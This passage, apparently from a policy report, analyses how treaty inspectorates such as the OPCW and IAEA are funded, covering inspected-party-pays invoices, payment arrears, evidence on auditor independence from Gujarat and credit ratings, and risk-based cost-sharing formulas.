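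Delays in destroying the weapons probably explain the largest part of the shortfall. The OPCW later began reducing its forecasts by 30% to allow for possessor states' optimistic schedules. If it had done so from the start, it would have budgeted for $16.4 million, about $7 million less than it did. A further $1.3 million may reflect late invoices and other forecasting errors, and the remaining $3 million is invoices that states had not paid, though this division is only rough.

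States that fell behind schedule owed nothing for inspections that had not taken place, so they were not free-riding. The delays still harmed the OPCW because it had planned its spending around the income from those inspections.

Some of the late payments were the OPCW's fault. Officials told GAO that the OPCW sent invoices late, and that states withheld payment when an invoice contained mistakes. Assessed contributions leave less room for such disputes, because a state can calculate what it owes from the budget and the scale of assessments. The amount on an invoice depends on details such as the number of inspectors and the length of the visit, which the state may want to check.

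The United States and Russia often paid several years late because their governments had trouble budgeting for the expense and getting the money approved. In June 2002 the United States owed $1.4 million of the roughly $2 million outstanding, while the 30 members at least two years behind on their assessed contributions owed just under $1 million in total. The possessor states eventually paid most of what they owed, and their total debt fell every year.

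Later debts have been harder to collect. The OPCW's *Cash Situation and the Use of the Working Capital Fund* (2020) lists €6.6 million in unpaid inspection invoices, of which €3.7 million had been outstanding since 2014. The total was still €6.5 million by January 2024, according to the OPCW. Syria owed €4.4 million, the United States €1.3 million and Libya €0.5 million. Japan and Iraq owed smaller amounts.

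Syria had no unpaid assessed contributions from earlier years and owed €6,791 for 2024. Its unpaid inspection invoices were about 650 times that amount. A scale based on income sets contributions that even a very poor state can pay, but it makes the inspectorate depend on a few rich members. When the inspected party pays, the inspectorate depends on whichever states have the weapons, and some of them may be nearly bankrupt.

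Invoices now bring in very little because the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023. The OPCW expected to receive only €1.7 million from them in 2024 and far less in 2026. It therefore depended almost entirely on assessed contributions when its largest contributor fell behind on payments. The OPCW could issue new invoices for the weapons found in Syria, but the new government may find them no easier to pay than the old one did.

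The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a third arrangement, in which some hosts pay for monitoring equipment. The treaty's organisation pays to run the 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously. Host states must maintain the 120 auxiliary stations, which send data on request, while the organisation pays mainly for transmitting and authenticating the data. A host that neglects its station does not go into debt, but the equipment may fail, and all members then lose the data.

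The organisation has reported that some developing countries struggle to maintain their auxiliary stations, and the European Union has paid for repairs. Comparing how reliably the two kinds of station deliver data would help show whether making hosts pay leads to neglect. The comparison would have to be between countries of similar wealth, since a poor host might struggle to keep a station running under either rule.

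### Getting members to pay

Prepayment would solve several problems with invoices. GAO reported that the State Department was considering paying inspectors' salary costs in advance. A possessor state could deposit the expected cost of a year's inspections and settle the difference at the end. If it deposited $1 million and inspections cost only $700,000, the OPCW would carry $300,000 over to the next year. States would then have a reason to submit realistic destruction schedules, since an optimistic one would tie up their money. The OPCW would also have the cash even if it was slow to prepare the final invoice.

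The OPCW could hardly refuse to inspect a state that missed its deposit, because the state might then destroy weapons without anyone watching. It would do better to require payment before granting something the state wants, such as permission to convert a former weapons plant to civilian use. Neither form of prepayment would secure money from a state that has none.

The usual remedy for late contributions is a larger working capital fund. In 2014 OPCW members decided to reduce theirs from €9.9 million to €4.2 million and put the difference towards a new computer system. Two years later, the OPCW had to take €3 million from the smaller fund to cover a cash shortage. By August 2020 it had rebuilt the fund to €8.1 million. The OPCW's *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) credit this rebuilding and careful budget management with improving its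 finances, but they still list non-payment as a significant risk.

By November 2026 the OPCW had spent its €8 million reserve, enough for about five weeks of a normal year. To get through a year without American money, it would need €17 million and would have nothing left for the next year. A larger reserve could also encourage members to pay late by making the consequences less serious.

The IAEA punishes persistent debtors by taking away a state's vote when it is more than two years in arrears. Carlson and Tilemann believe this has been enough to prevent prolonged default so far. But the rule mostly affects states whose contributions are small. Findlay reports that 11 states were liable to lose their votes in September 2015, most of them poor. The United States can pay nine months late every year without coming near the two-year limit.

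The UN has a similar rule. The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026) reports that Venezuela had lost its vote in the General Assembly and owed $38 million, while the United States owed the regular budget nearly $2.2 billion. About $760 million of the American debt was the contribution for 2026, which had just fallen due. The rest was slightly less than two years' contributions at the 2026 rate. A government can also pay just enough to stay below the limit, as the United States did in 1999.

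Members could suspend a late payer's vote after six months instead of two years, or charge interest. At 5%, interest on €17 million for nine months would be about €640,000. However, a government withholding its dues may not pay the interest either, and a large contributor could threaten to leave. A payment plan is more useful for states that want to pay but cannot find the money at once. The IAEA had such plans with five members in 2015.

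An endowment would reduce the inspectorate's dependence on annual payments. Findlay recommends one for the IAEA, along with an emergency fund that could receive the budget surpluses the agency now returns to its members. At a return of 4% a year after inflation, however, the OPCW would need an endowment of €500 million to produce €20 million a year, and about €2.1 billion to fund its whole budget. Governments that resist small annual increases are unlikely to pay 25 years' contributions in advance. They might also reduce their contributions by whatever the endowment earned. A smaller endowment might be feasible, and €100 million would produce €4 million a year for inspections that could not wait for late contributions.

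## Does the payer influence what inspectors find?

Inspectors may hesitate to displease whoever pays them, even when the money arrives on time. Critics of charging the inspected state can compare it to a company paying its own auditor, but the comparison is fair only if payment alone gives influence. A company normally also chooses its auditor and can stop paying if it dislikes the report, while an inspected state pays an inspectorate it did not choose.

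### Paying, choosing and stopping payment

Suppose an auditor discovers that a client is breaking the rules. The auditor gains by hiding this if

q × V > c × L,

where q is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing the client's money, V is the money at stake, c is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and L is what exposure would cost the auditor.

If the client chooses its auditor every year, an auditor that reports honestly risks losing the profit on future work. Suppose that profit is $50,000 and an honest report raises the chance of losing it by 60 percentage points. Honesty then costs the auditor $30,000 on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of exposure and exposure would cost $200,000, lying costs $10,000 on average, so the auditor has a financial incentive to lie.

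Now suppose an outside body chooses the auditor, but the client can refuse to pay the $10,000 fee for this audit. If honesty still raises the chance of losing the fee by 60 percentage points, it costs the auditor an expected $6,000, which is less than lying would cost. If the client must pay the whole fee in advance, whatever the auditor finds, q is zero and honesty costs the auditor nothing.

Payment therefore gives influence only if the payer can choose the auditor or stop paying. The ability to stop paying matters more when more money is at stake, so a state that supplies a fifth of an inspectorate's income may have more influence than one that owes a single invoice. Bribery is possible under any of these arrangements, and only a good chance of exposure discourages it.

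### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly report from an auditor whom they hire and pay. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

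The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

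Near the end of the second year, the colleges took repeat readings at plants in both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random |
| Average payment per audit (rupees) | 24,000 | 45,000 |
| Pollution readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust and soot readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
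| Dust and soot readings just under the limit, according to repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest firms. Auditors in the new system still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

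The effect on pollution was smaller. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

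Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports apparently changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them. Independent treaty inspectors could likewise have little effect if the treaty's members ignored the violations they reported.

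The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because it introduced random assignment, fixed pay from a pool and repeat readings together, and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues doubted that every part would work alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, they would look for lenient ones even if the auditors were paid from a pool.

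Two findings give some evidence about the separate parts of the new system. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. The number of firms auditing in the new system also rose from 18 to 27 at about the same time, so the change of auditors may explain some of the increase. The second finding is more useful for treaties. Auditors whose readings for a client had recently been repeated became more accurate at old-system plants, which still hired and paid them. This tentative result suggests that repeat checks can improve honesty even when the audited party pays.

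The experiment also did not test who should pay into the pool, because the researchers had raised the money themselves. If each plant had had to contribute 45,000 rupees, the auditors would have had the same reasons to report honestly. The results are strong evidence against letting a plant hire its own auditor, but little evidence against charging it for the audit.

A later study from Italy looks more directly at the power to choose the auditor. Until 2011, Italian mayors appointed the auditors who checked their towns' accounts. The government then began assigning auditors at random, starting at different times in different towns. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the reform broke the connections between mayors and auditors, and that the towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments improved. The effect was largest where mayors were most likely to have captured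 their auditors. It was also larger where the auditors had more expertise, so an inspectorate should not send people at random to sites they do not understand.

### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. The largest agencies used to charge the investors who read the ratings, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) reports that Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, and uses the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

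When S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, which they took as signs that S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer. This makes it harder to attribute the increase to a general change in S&P's standards.

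But a higher rating may be a more accurate one. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argued that a contract with the issuer should give an agency better access to private information. If S&P had previously been too cautious because it knew too little, the increase would have corrected an error. In support of the argument, Bonsall found that agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors.

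Both studies found that ratings changed when the payer did, but they reached different conclusions about whether the change made ratings less reliable. Bonsall's test is more relevant because investors want to know which bonds will default. But even if ratings became more accurate on average, the agencies could still have been too generous to their most profitable clients. Duflo and colleagues cite evidence consistent with this from a later period, in work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged issuers had more business at stake.

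Issuers can also choose among agencies, and that may matter more than the fee. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that this "rating shopping" leads agencies to inflate ratings, but argues that removing the incentive would not by itself make ratings accurate. According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), S&P and Moody's inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities and later reached settlements with the US government over their part in the financial crisis. In 2008, New York's attorney general tried to weaken the link between the fee and the rating by getting the agencies to agree to payment up front.

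### What an inspected state can do

A state that dislikes the OPCW's findings cannot hire a different inspectorate. The OPCW pays its inspectors' salaries whether or not the state settles its invoice, so an inspector who reports a violation loses nothing personally. The managers who balance the budget may worry more about an unpaid invoice, but the sums have been small. In 2002 the OPCW expected $2.6 million in reimbursements from possessor states, less than 5% of its budget of about $54 million.

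A state can still delay payment or dispute an invoice. The United States and Russia often paid the OPCW years late, but GAO reported no sign that either withheld money to change a finding. However, GAO was studying the OPCW's budget and might have missed such an attempt.

A state can influence findings more directly by refusing individual inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW sends each member the names of its inspectors, and the member has 30 days to reject any of them. Suppose an inspectorate has 100 inspectors, 20 of whom are especially good at finding what a certain state wants to hide. A team of five picked at random would have a 68% chance of including at least one of the 20, but no chance if the state had rejected all 20 beforehand.

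Changing who pays for inspections would not remove a state's power to reject individual inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors, even though the agency's members fund inspections collectively.

### How large contributors put pressure on inspectorates

Under collective funding, pressure can come from a state that inspectors never visit or from one they visit often. In 2002 the United States had a large chemical weapons stockpile and was due to pay about 22% of the OPCW's assessed budget, or roughly $11 million. That was about eight times the $1.4 million it owed in inspection invoices, so its regular contribution gave it far more leverage than the invoices did.

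The best-documented case of a contributor acting against an inspectorate is the United States' effort in 2002 to remove José Bustani, who had led the OPCW since 1997. He had won a second term by acclamation in May 2000. On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked him to resign, and on 21 March the United States asked the Executive Council to pass a motion of no confidence in him. Seventeen members supported the motion, five opposed it and 18 abstained, leaving it well short of the 28 votes it needed. The United States then called for a special conference of all the members, which dismissed him with immediate effect on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

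The United States clearly led the effort to remove Bustani. The State Department told GAO that members had voted him out "at U.S. initiative". In *Judgment No. 2232* (2003), the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies, concluded that the conference had felt bound to dismiss him "at the insistent request of the United States".

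The role of money is less certain. Bustani told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The tribunal found his dismissal unlawful on other grounds and did not rule on this allegation. The OPCW denied that a single state was solely responsible for the dismissal. By October 2002 the State Department was providing an extra $2 million, which the OPCW could spend only on activities the United States agreed to. The money may have been a reward for the change of leadership, but the organisation also had a large deficit, and other governments were contributing too.

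The American government's stated reasons for seeking José Bustani's removal as head of the OPCW were poor financial management, a lack of transparency, damage to staff morale and, according to GAO, attempts to interfere with UN weapons inspections in Iraq. The financial complaint had some basis because the OPCW had overspent by more than $2.8 million in 2000, but late American payments had made its cash shortage worse. Bustani has long maintained that the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty.

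Even if the United States did threaten the budget, its diplomatic influence alone might have secured the votes. There is also no evidence that the dismissal changed the result of any inspection. But it showed future Directors-General that the largest contributor could have them removed within two months. That might make them more cautious about accusing the United States or one of its allies, even when an inspector's report supports the accusation.

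The IAEA has also faced financial pressure. In 1982 the United States suspended its participation and payments after other members rejected Israel's credentials at the agency's annual conference. It returned the following year. The dispute concerned Israel's standing in the agency, so the United States was not using money to influence a finding. The American arrears that brought the OPCW close to suspending operations in late 2026 also show how much harm a large contributor can do, whatever its motive.

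### Protecting findings under either rule

The main protections from the Gujarat experiment would work whether the inspected state or all members paid. One is to fix the charge in advance so it does not depend on the result. The OPCW partly does this by charging a standard rate per inspector-day. But if a bad finding leads to longer visits, the state's bill still rises, which gives the state a reason to dispute the finding. An annual charge that members set before the inspections would avoid this.

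Paying inspectors from a central pool separates their income from any one state's bill, but this protects them only if the pool can survive without that state's money. The OPCW could have managed without its reimbursements in 2002, but hardly without a fifth of its budget. A pool therefore needs a substantial reserve before it offers much protection against its largest contributors.

Random assignment prevents a state from getting the inspectors it prefers and managers from sending a lenient team to an important member. The inspectorate should draw only from people qualified for the type of site, since the Italian results suggest that expertise matters. A state could keep a limited right to reject inspectors, perhaps two or three a year, for reasons such as suspected spying. In the earlier example, rejecting three of the 20 best inspectors would reduce the state's chance of meeting at least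 one of the 20 only from 68% to about 63%.

Repeat checks are probably the most valuable of these measures, because they also discourage bribery and carelessness. If a second team rechecks a random fifth of all sites, an inspector who falsifies the results at five sites has a 67% chance of having at least one of them rechecked, and one who falsifies ten has an 89% chance. The second team should not report to the managers who sent the first, just as the colleges in Gujarat did not compete with the auditors they checked. Inspectors cannot recheck weapons that a state has destroyed, but a second team could review the recordings and analyse duplicate samples.

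These measures protect inspectors, so they would not have saved the job of Bustani, who headed the inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention already forbids the Director-General and staff to take instructions from any government. The Administrative Tribunal added that members may dismiss a Director-General only in exceptional cases, such as grave misconduct, and only after a fair hearing before an independent body. A new agreement could include that rule in its text.

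It would also need a better deterrent. The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost salary, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs, but it ordered the OPCW to pay, so all the members shared the bill, including those that had voted to keep him. At its usual 22% share, the United States would have paid about €11,000 of the moral damages.

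## Should the states that create a risk pay for checking it?

Governments judge a payment rule partly by whether it seems fair. A country without reactors may well object to helping pay for inspections of other countries' reactors. A risk-creator-pays rule addresses that objection by charging each state in proportion to the danger its activities create. The idea comes from environmental policy, where governments first adopted it for economic reasons.

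### The polluter-pays principle

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, gave the first international definition of the polluter-pays principle. Under its *Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies* (1972), a polluter should bear the cost of the measures that public authorities decide on to keep the environment "in an acceptable state". A paper mill, for example, should pay for its own filters, and the price of its paper should reflect the cost. The members wanted producers to use clean air and water sparingly. They also wanted to avoid distorting trade, since a mill whose government bought its filters could undercut a foreign mill that paid for its own. In the *Recommendation of the Council on the Implementation of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1974), they agreed as a general rule not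 to subsidise pollution control, with limited exceptions for industries in severe difficulty.

Neither text mentions fairness. The moral argument, that those who profit from an activity should not leave its costs to their neighbours, can lead to a different conclusion from the economic one. Charging for a weapons plant that closed 30 years ago may be fair, but it cannot make the plant any safer. The efficient solution can also seem unfair. The OECD's *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002) acknowledges that it is sometimes most efficient for the victim to pay the polluter. American aid for destroying Russia's chemical weapons was roughly such a payment.

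It is less clear whether a polluter should also pay for the government's inspectors. Under the OECD's *Application of the Polluter-Pays Principle to Accidental Pollution* (1989), which covers accidents at hazardous plants, the general budget normally pays for the authorities' own prevention work. Governments may charge hazardous plants special fees, including for detailed inspections, but the definition of a hazardous plant excludes nuclear and military sites. According to the 2002 review, some versions of the principle cover surveillance and inspection, but governments did not originally design it for pollution that crosses borders. Applying it to treaty inspections therefore extends it a long way.

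There are two alternatives to charging the states that create the risk. The beneficiary-pays principle charges each state in proportion to what it gains from verification. The ability-to-pay principle charges each state in proportion to its means, roughly as the UN scale of assessments does.

### A formula for sharing nuclear risk

The most detailed proposal for applying risk-creator-pays to arms control comes from Burford (2012), in *A Nuclear-User-Pays Model of International Security*. A board of experts, probably under the UN, would list every state's nuclear activities. For each activity, it would multiply the severity of what could go wrong by the probability that it will. A state's share of the cost would then be

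share = the state's total of severity × probability ÷ the same total for all states.

The list would include nuclear arsenals, stocks of material for weapons, reactors and every stage of fuel production from mining to reprocessing. It would also include nuclear-capable missiles and advanced industries whose products have both civilian and nuclear uses. A country with weak border controls but no nuclear activities would pay nothing, because anything smuggled across its borders would have been produced by other states. Border security would still affect the probabilities for states with nuclear activities.

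Suppose only three states exist, and the board makes the following estimates.

| State and activity | Severity | Chance per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed state: nuclear arsenal | $5 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion |
| Armed state: power reactors | $200 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $200 million |
| Reactor state: uranium enrichment plant | $500 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $500 million |
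| Reactor state: power reactors | $200 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $200 million |
| Exporter: machine tools with nuclear uses | $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million |

The armed state creates $5.2 billion of the $6 billion total, or 87%. If verification and related work cost $300 million a year, the armed state would pay $260 million.

To compare the three principles, suppose also that the states' national incomes are in the ratio 10:4:1. The exporter is small, but it lies between the other two and would suffer badly in a nuclear war, so it receives 30% of the benefit of verification. The reactor state also receives 30%, and the armed state receives 40%.

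| Annual payment | Armed state | Reactor state | Exporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-creator-pays | $260 million | $35 million | $5 million |
| Ability-to-pay | $200 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| Beneficiary-pays | $120 million | $90 million | $90 million |

The exporter would pay 18 times as much under beneficiary-pays as under risk-creator-pays. It would have every reason to claim that verification was worth little to it, and nobody could disprove this. National income is much easier to measure than the value a state gets from verification, which is a large part of the appeal of ability-to-pay.

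Burford suggests that the board might also consider the UN's allowances for developing countries, so the formula could reflect ability to pay. For disarmament, he would have nuclear-armed states and their allies pay to dismantle the weapons and verify the work, and he cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. Presumably he includes the allies because they rely on the same weapons for protection. He also expects governments facing such a bill to pass part of it on to their nuclear companies, which would then have a reason to operate more safely.

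### Who gains from safeguards?

In *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan (2009) rejected a scheme in which states would contribute to IAEA safeguards according to the number and kinds of inspected facilities on their soil. He objected that this "ignores that the nonproliferation benefits of the safeguards are shared by all states". He wanted all governments, with or without nuclear power, to increase their funding substantially, and thought that industry and charitable foundations could contribute too. One of the replies in a later collection of the same title accepted that states without nuclear weapons should share the cost, provided the money did not come out of the technical aid they needed.

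Burford agrees that every state benefits from safeguards, but argues that a few states create a risk that all endure, while only those that run the plants get the electricity and profits. He also thinks charging everyone is bad politics. Many developing countries have been slow to carry out Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to help keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading. Burford attributes this partly to a lack of means, but also to resentment at having to deal with a danger that others created.

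The two arguments measure the benefit from different starting points. Suppose a country has no reactors and would face no nuclear risk if its neighbours had none. The neighbours' reactors would cost it an expected $10 million a year without safeguards, but only $4 million with them. Safeguards are therefore worth $6 million a year to this country, as Sagan's argument implies. But it is still $4 million a year worse off than if nobody had built the reactors, and a bill for inspecting them would add to that loss.

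The right starting point depends on whether the neighbours were entitled to build. They were entitled to build civilian reactors, because Article IV of the NPT recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the countries without reactors accepted it when they joined. The treaty contains no comparable right to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, and Article VI commits members to negotiate towards disarmament. Burford's argument is therefore stronger for arsenals than for civilian reactors.

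IAEA inspectors do not check arsenals, however, so if the members used Burford's formula to fund safeguards, the armed state would pay 87% of a budget spent mostly on inspecting other countries. Burford can reply that nuclear arsenals encourage other states to seek their own, and he cites analysts who believe this. But the armed state would then be paying for its weapons' effect on other governments' decisions, which is much harder to estimate than the risk of an accident.

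### When the charge fails to follow the risk

Burford hopes the charge would also encourage states to disarm and improve safety. That requires a state's bill to fall when it reduces its risk, but under his formula the bill falls least for the state that creates the most risk.

Suppose the armed state scraps enough weapons to halve the risk from its arsenal. Its expected harm falls 48%, from $5.2 billion to $2.7 billion, but the world total also falls, to $3.5 billion. The armed state still creates 77% of the total, so it pays $231 million, only 11% less than before. The reactor state's bill rises from $35 million to $60 million, although it has changed nothing. If all three states halved their risks together, none would save anything, because their shares of the total would stay the same.

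When a state reduces its risk by a small percentage, its bill falls by that percentage multiplied by (1 − its share). For each 1% reduction in risk, the armed state, with a share of 87%, saves about 0.13% of its bill, while the reactor state, with a share of 12%, saves about 0.88%.

A fixed price for risk would correct this. At $50,000 for every $1 million of expected harm, the three states would again pay $300 million in total. If the armed state then halved the risk from its arsenal, its bill would fall to $135 million and the others' bills would stay the same. But total income would fall to $175 million, perhaps just as the inspectorate needed more staff to watch the weapons being dismantled. Members would need a reserve or an ordinary assessed contribution to cover the shortfall.

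Even a fixed price would be a weak incentive to disarm. It charges states only 5 cents for each dollar of expected harm, because it has to cover just the cost of verification. The United States spends tens of billions of dollars a year on its nuclear forces, so a saving of $125 million would hardly affect its decisions. Civilian operators would barely notice the charge either. Shea puts the IAEA's spending on nuclear verification in 2005 at about $121 million. The world's reactors generated roughly 2,600 billion kilowatt-hours that year, so charging the whole sum to their operators would have added about 0.005 cents per kilowatt-hour to their costs.

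The charge might affect decisions that are already close. If the reactor state closed its enrichment plant and imported fuel, its annual bill under Burford's formula would fall from $35 million to $11 million. A small national enrichment plant may make little commercial sense anyway, so saving $24 million a year could help persuade a government to give it up. In most other cases, fairness is the better reason for charging the states that create the risk.

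### Inspected states, absent states and disputed scores

Risk-creator-pays and inspected-party-pays can have opposite effects on a state's incentive to accept inspectors. Other governments cannot see inside an enrichment plant, and regular inspections reduce their uncertainty. Suppose the board's estimate for the plant is 1 in 1,000 with inspections and would be 1 in 250 without them. If the reactor state turned inspectors away, the expected harm from the plant would rise to $2 billion, and the state's annual bill under risk-creator-pays would rise from $35 million to $88 million. Under inspected-party-pays, the state would save money by keeping inspectors out. This difference is probably the best argument for risk-weighted shares.

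Charging by risk works only for states that belong to the agreement. If the armed state left and the budget stayed at $300 million, the reactor state's bill would rise from $35 million to $262.5 million, and that state would probably leave too. A formula that puts most of the cost on one state depends heavily on that state's consent. A risk-weighted IAEA budget could charge India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT but already belong to the agency. North Korea left the agency in 1994 and would pay nothing.

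Members would also dispute the scores. Burford argues that nuclear deterrence must receive a very high score even if war is unlikely, because a nuclear war would be so destructive, but that still leaves a wide range of possible scores. If the board put the chance of the arsenal causing a disaster at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the armed state's share would fall from 87% to 47%, and its bill from $260 million to $140 million. The reactor state's bill would quadruple to $140 million.

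Differences of this size are quite possible. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear deterrence brought the risk of major war close to zero, while other scholars have argued that nuclear war is eventually inevitable unless the yearly risk keeps falling. Joseph Nye, who served in the US Defense Department, criticised such calculations for assuming that the risk is the same every year and independent of what happened in other years. The engineer Martin Hellman believes that analysts can do better by combining the rates of many smaller failures, as they do for nuclear reactors. But engineers have long records of how often pumps fail, while analysts have only a few nuclear crises from which to estimate how often leaders miscalculate.

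Supporters of nuclear deterrence would raise a more basic objection, that the formula includes the harm an arsenal might cause but leaves out the wars it might prevent. If the board accepted that the armed state's weapons prevented conventional wars with an expected cost of $6 billion a year, the arsenal would reduce the world's total risk, and the armed state could ask the others to pay it. Burford doubts that nuclear weapons still make the world safer on balance, but an armed state would be very unlikely to accept a formula based on that view.

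The board would also need information that states would rather keep to themselves. A country's bill would rise if an operator admitted to poor security or if inspectors reported a weakness, so the state would have a financial reason to contest the inspectors' findings. Burford suggests that the board could estimate secret military programmes from many sources, and he recognises that publishing the details might help someone build a weapon. He leaves open who would collect the money and how they would deal with a state that refused to pay.

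### Which costs should follow the risk?

Economic theory suggests a compromise in which risk creators pay for only part of the inspectorate's work. In *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, Polinsky and Shavell (1992) show that the best fine rises to reflect variable enforcement costs, which increase with the number of people who commit harmful acts, but does not directly depend on fixed costs, which stay the same however many do. Intuitively, one more offence adds to the variable costs, so the offender should take them into account, while the fixed costs would exist anyway.

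The same reasoning applies to the costs a safeguarded plant adds, even though operating one is not an offence. If a country opens another enrichment plant, inspections take more days in total. But the inspectorate would need its headquarters and much of its laboratory whether or not the plant opened.

Projections the IAEA made in 1990 give a rough idea of how the bill would divide. Under existing agreements, the agency expected safeguards to cost $57.4 million in 1991 and to involve 10,900 days of routine inspection. If the remaining states without nuclear weapons had put all their nuclear activities under safeguards, the total would have been $68.5 million and 13,900 days. The extra 3,000 days would have cost about $3,700 each, compared with an average of nearly $5,300 for the days already required.

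At $3,700 a day, the inspected states would have paid about $40 million of the $57.4 million, and all members would have shared the remaining $17 million. This split is approximate because inspections in new countries may cost more or less than additional inspections in countries that inspectors already visit.

The theory also assumes an authority that can fine anyone it catches, but treaty members can charge only states that have joined, and mostly for what they have declared.

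### What IAEA members could not agree on

IAEA members argued about risk-based contributions from 1989 to 1991. Their annual conference had asked for a long-term formula for sharing the cost of safeguards, and the agency's board set up a working group open to every member. Cuba submitted the paper that became the main basis for discussion. It proposed starting from the UN's economic criteria and suggested some special factors that members could add:

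- whether a state had nuclear weapons
- how many of its plants needed safeguards
- how much of its electricity came from nuclear power
- what percentage of its nuclear facilities was under safeguards
- how many days inspectors spent there.

Under these factors, very different countries would have paid the most. A formula based on inspection days would have charged Japan, West Germany and Canada heavily, because they had large civilian industries under full safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union would have paid little, because inspectors spent little time there. A formula based on nuclear weapons would have charged those two heavily and the other three little.

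Belgium proposed that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, along with Soviet Ukraine and Byelorussia, pay for any growth in the safeguards budget beyond inflation. These countries were exempt from full safeguards, and ending the exemption would have cost the agency $75 million, according to its staff. In Belgium's experience, an inspected country spent at least as much as the agency did, so Belgium argued that the exempt states were saving at least $75 million. Italy wanted the countries with permanent seats on the agency's board to pay for the growth. They held those seats because they had the most advanced nuclear technology, and Italy made the beneficiary-pays argument that they therefore gained the most from nuclear energy.

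In May 1990 the group agreed on six principles. Under these principles, all members had a right and a duty to contribute, some would receive relief according to their ability to pay, and unspecified "criteria and factors" would determine how much each paid. That wording left the main disagreement unresolved. The group's next chairman, Jean-Pierre Vettovaglia of Switzerland, told the board in June 1991 that the principles had immediately met with reservations and conflicting interpretations.

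According to the IAEA's published record of that meeting, the representative of the Philippines called it "irrefutable" that the states which owned or operated nuclear facilities were responsible for financing safeguards. Germany answered that safeguards, like nuclear safety, were in every country's interest, and Canada also rejected the idea that they served only states with nuclear power. Saudi Arabia complained that it paid almost as much as all the members that received relief combined. It had no activities under safeguards, while some of those members did. It wanted relief to depend on how much a country used nuclear energy as well as on its income.

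Many of these positions matched the speakers' financial interests. The Philippines had no working power reactor, and Germany had about twenty. The American position is harder to explain this way. The United States was already the largest contributor and would have paid far less under a formula based on inspection days, but it wanted contributions to depend on capacity to pay. It may have preferred a scale that left no room for argument about its nuclear weapons.

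Brazil and Argentina suggested that inspectors concentrate on the plants and materials that posed the greatest risk of spreading weapons. This would save money without changing any country's share of the cost. It would also have been easier to adopt than a new payment formula, since inspectors have to decide where to spend their time under any payment rule. But it could not satisfy a country that objected to paying at all.

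The board simply forwarded the chairman's report and the record of the debate to the annual conference. When members voted in 2000 to phase out poorer states' relief, they again left out any nuclear factor. In 2016 Findlay still called the funding system inequitable, partly because the nuclear industry had changed so much since the agency was founded.

### Charging the industry

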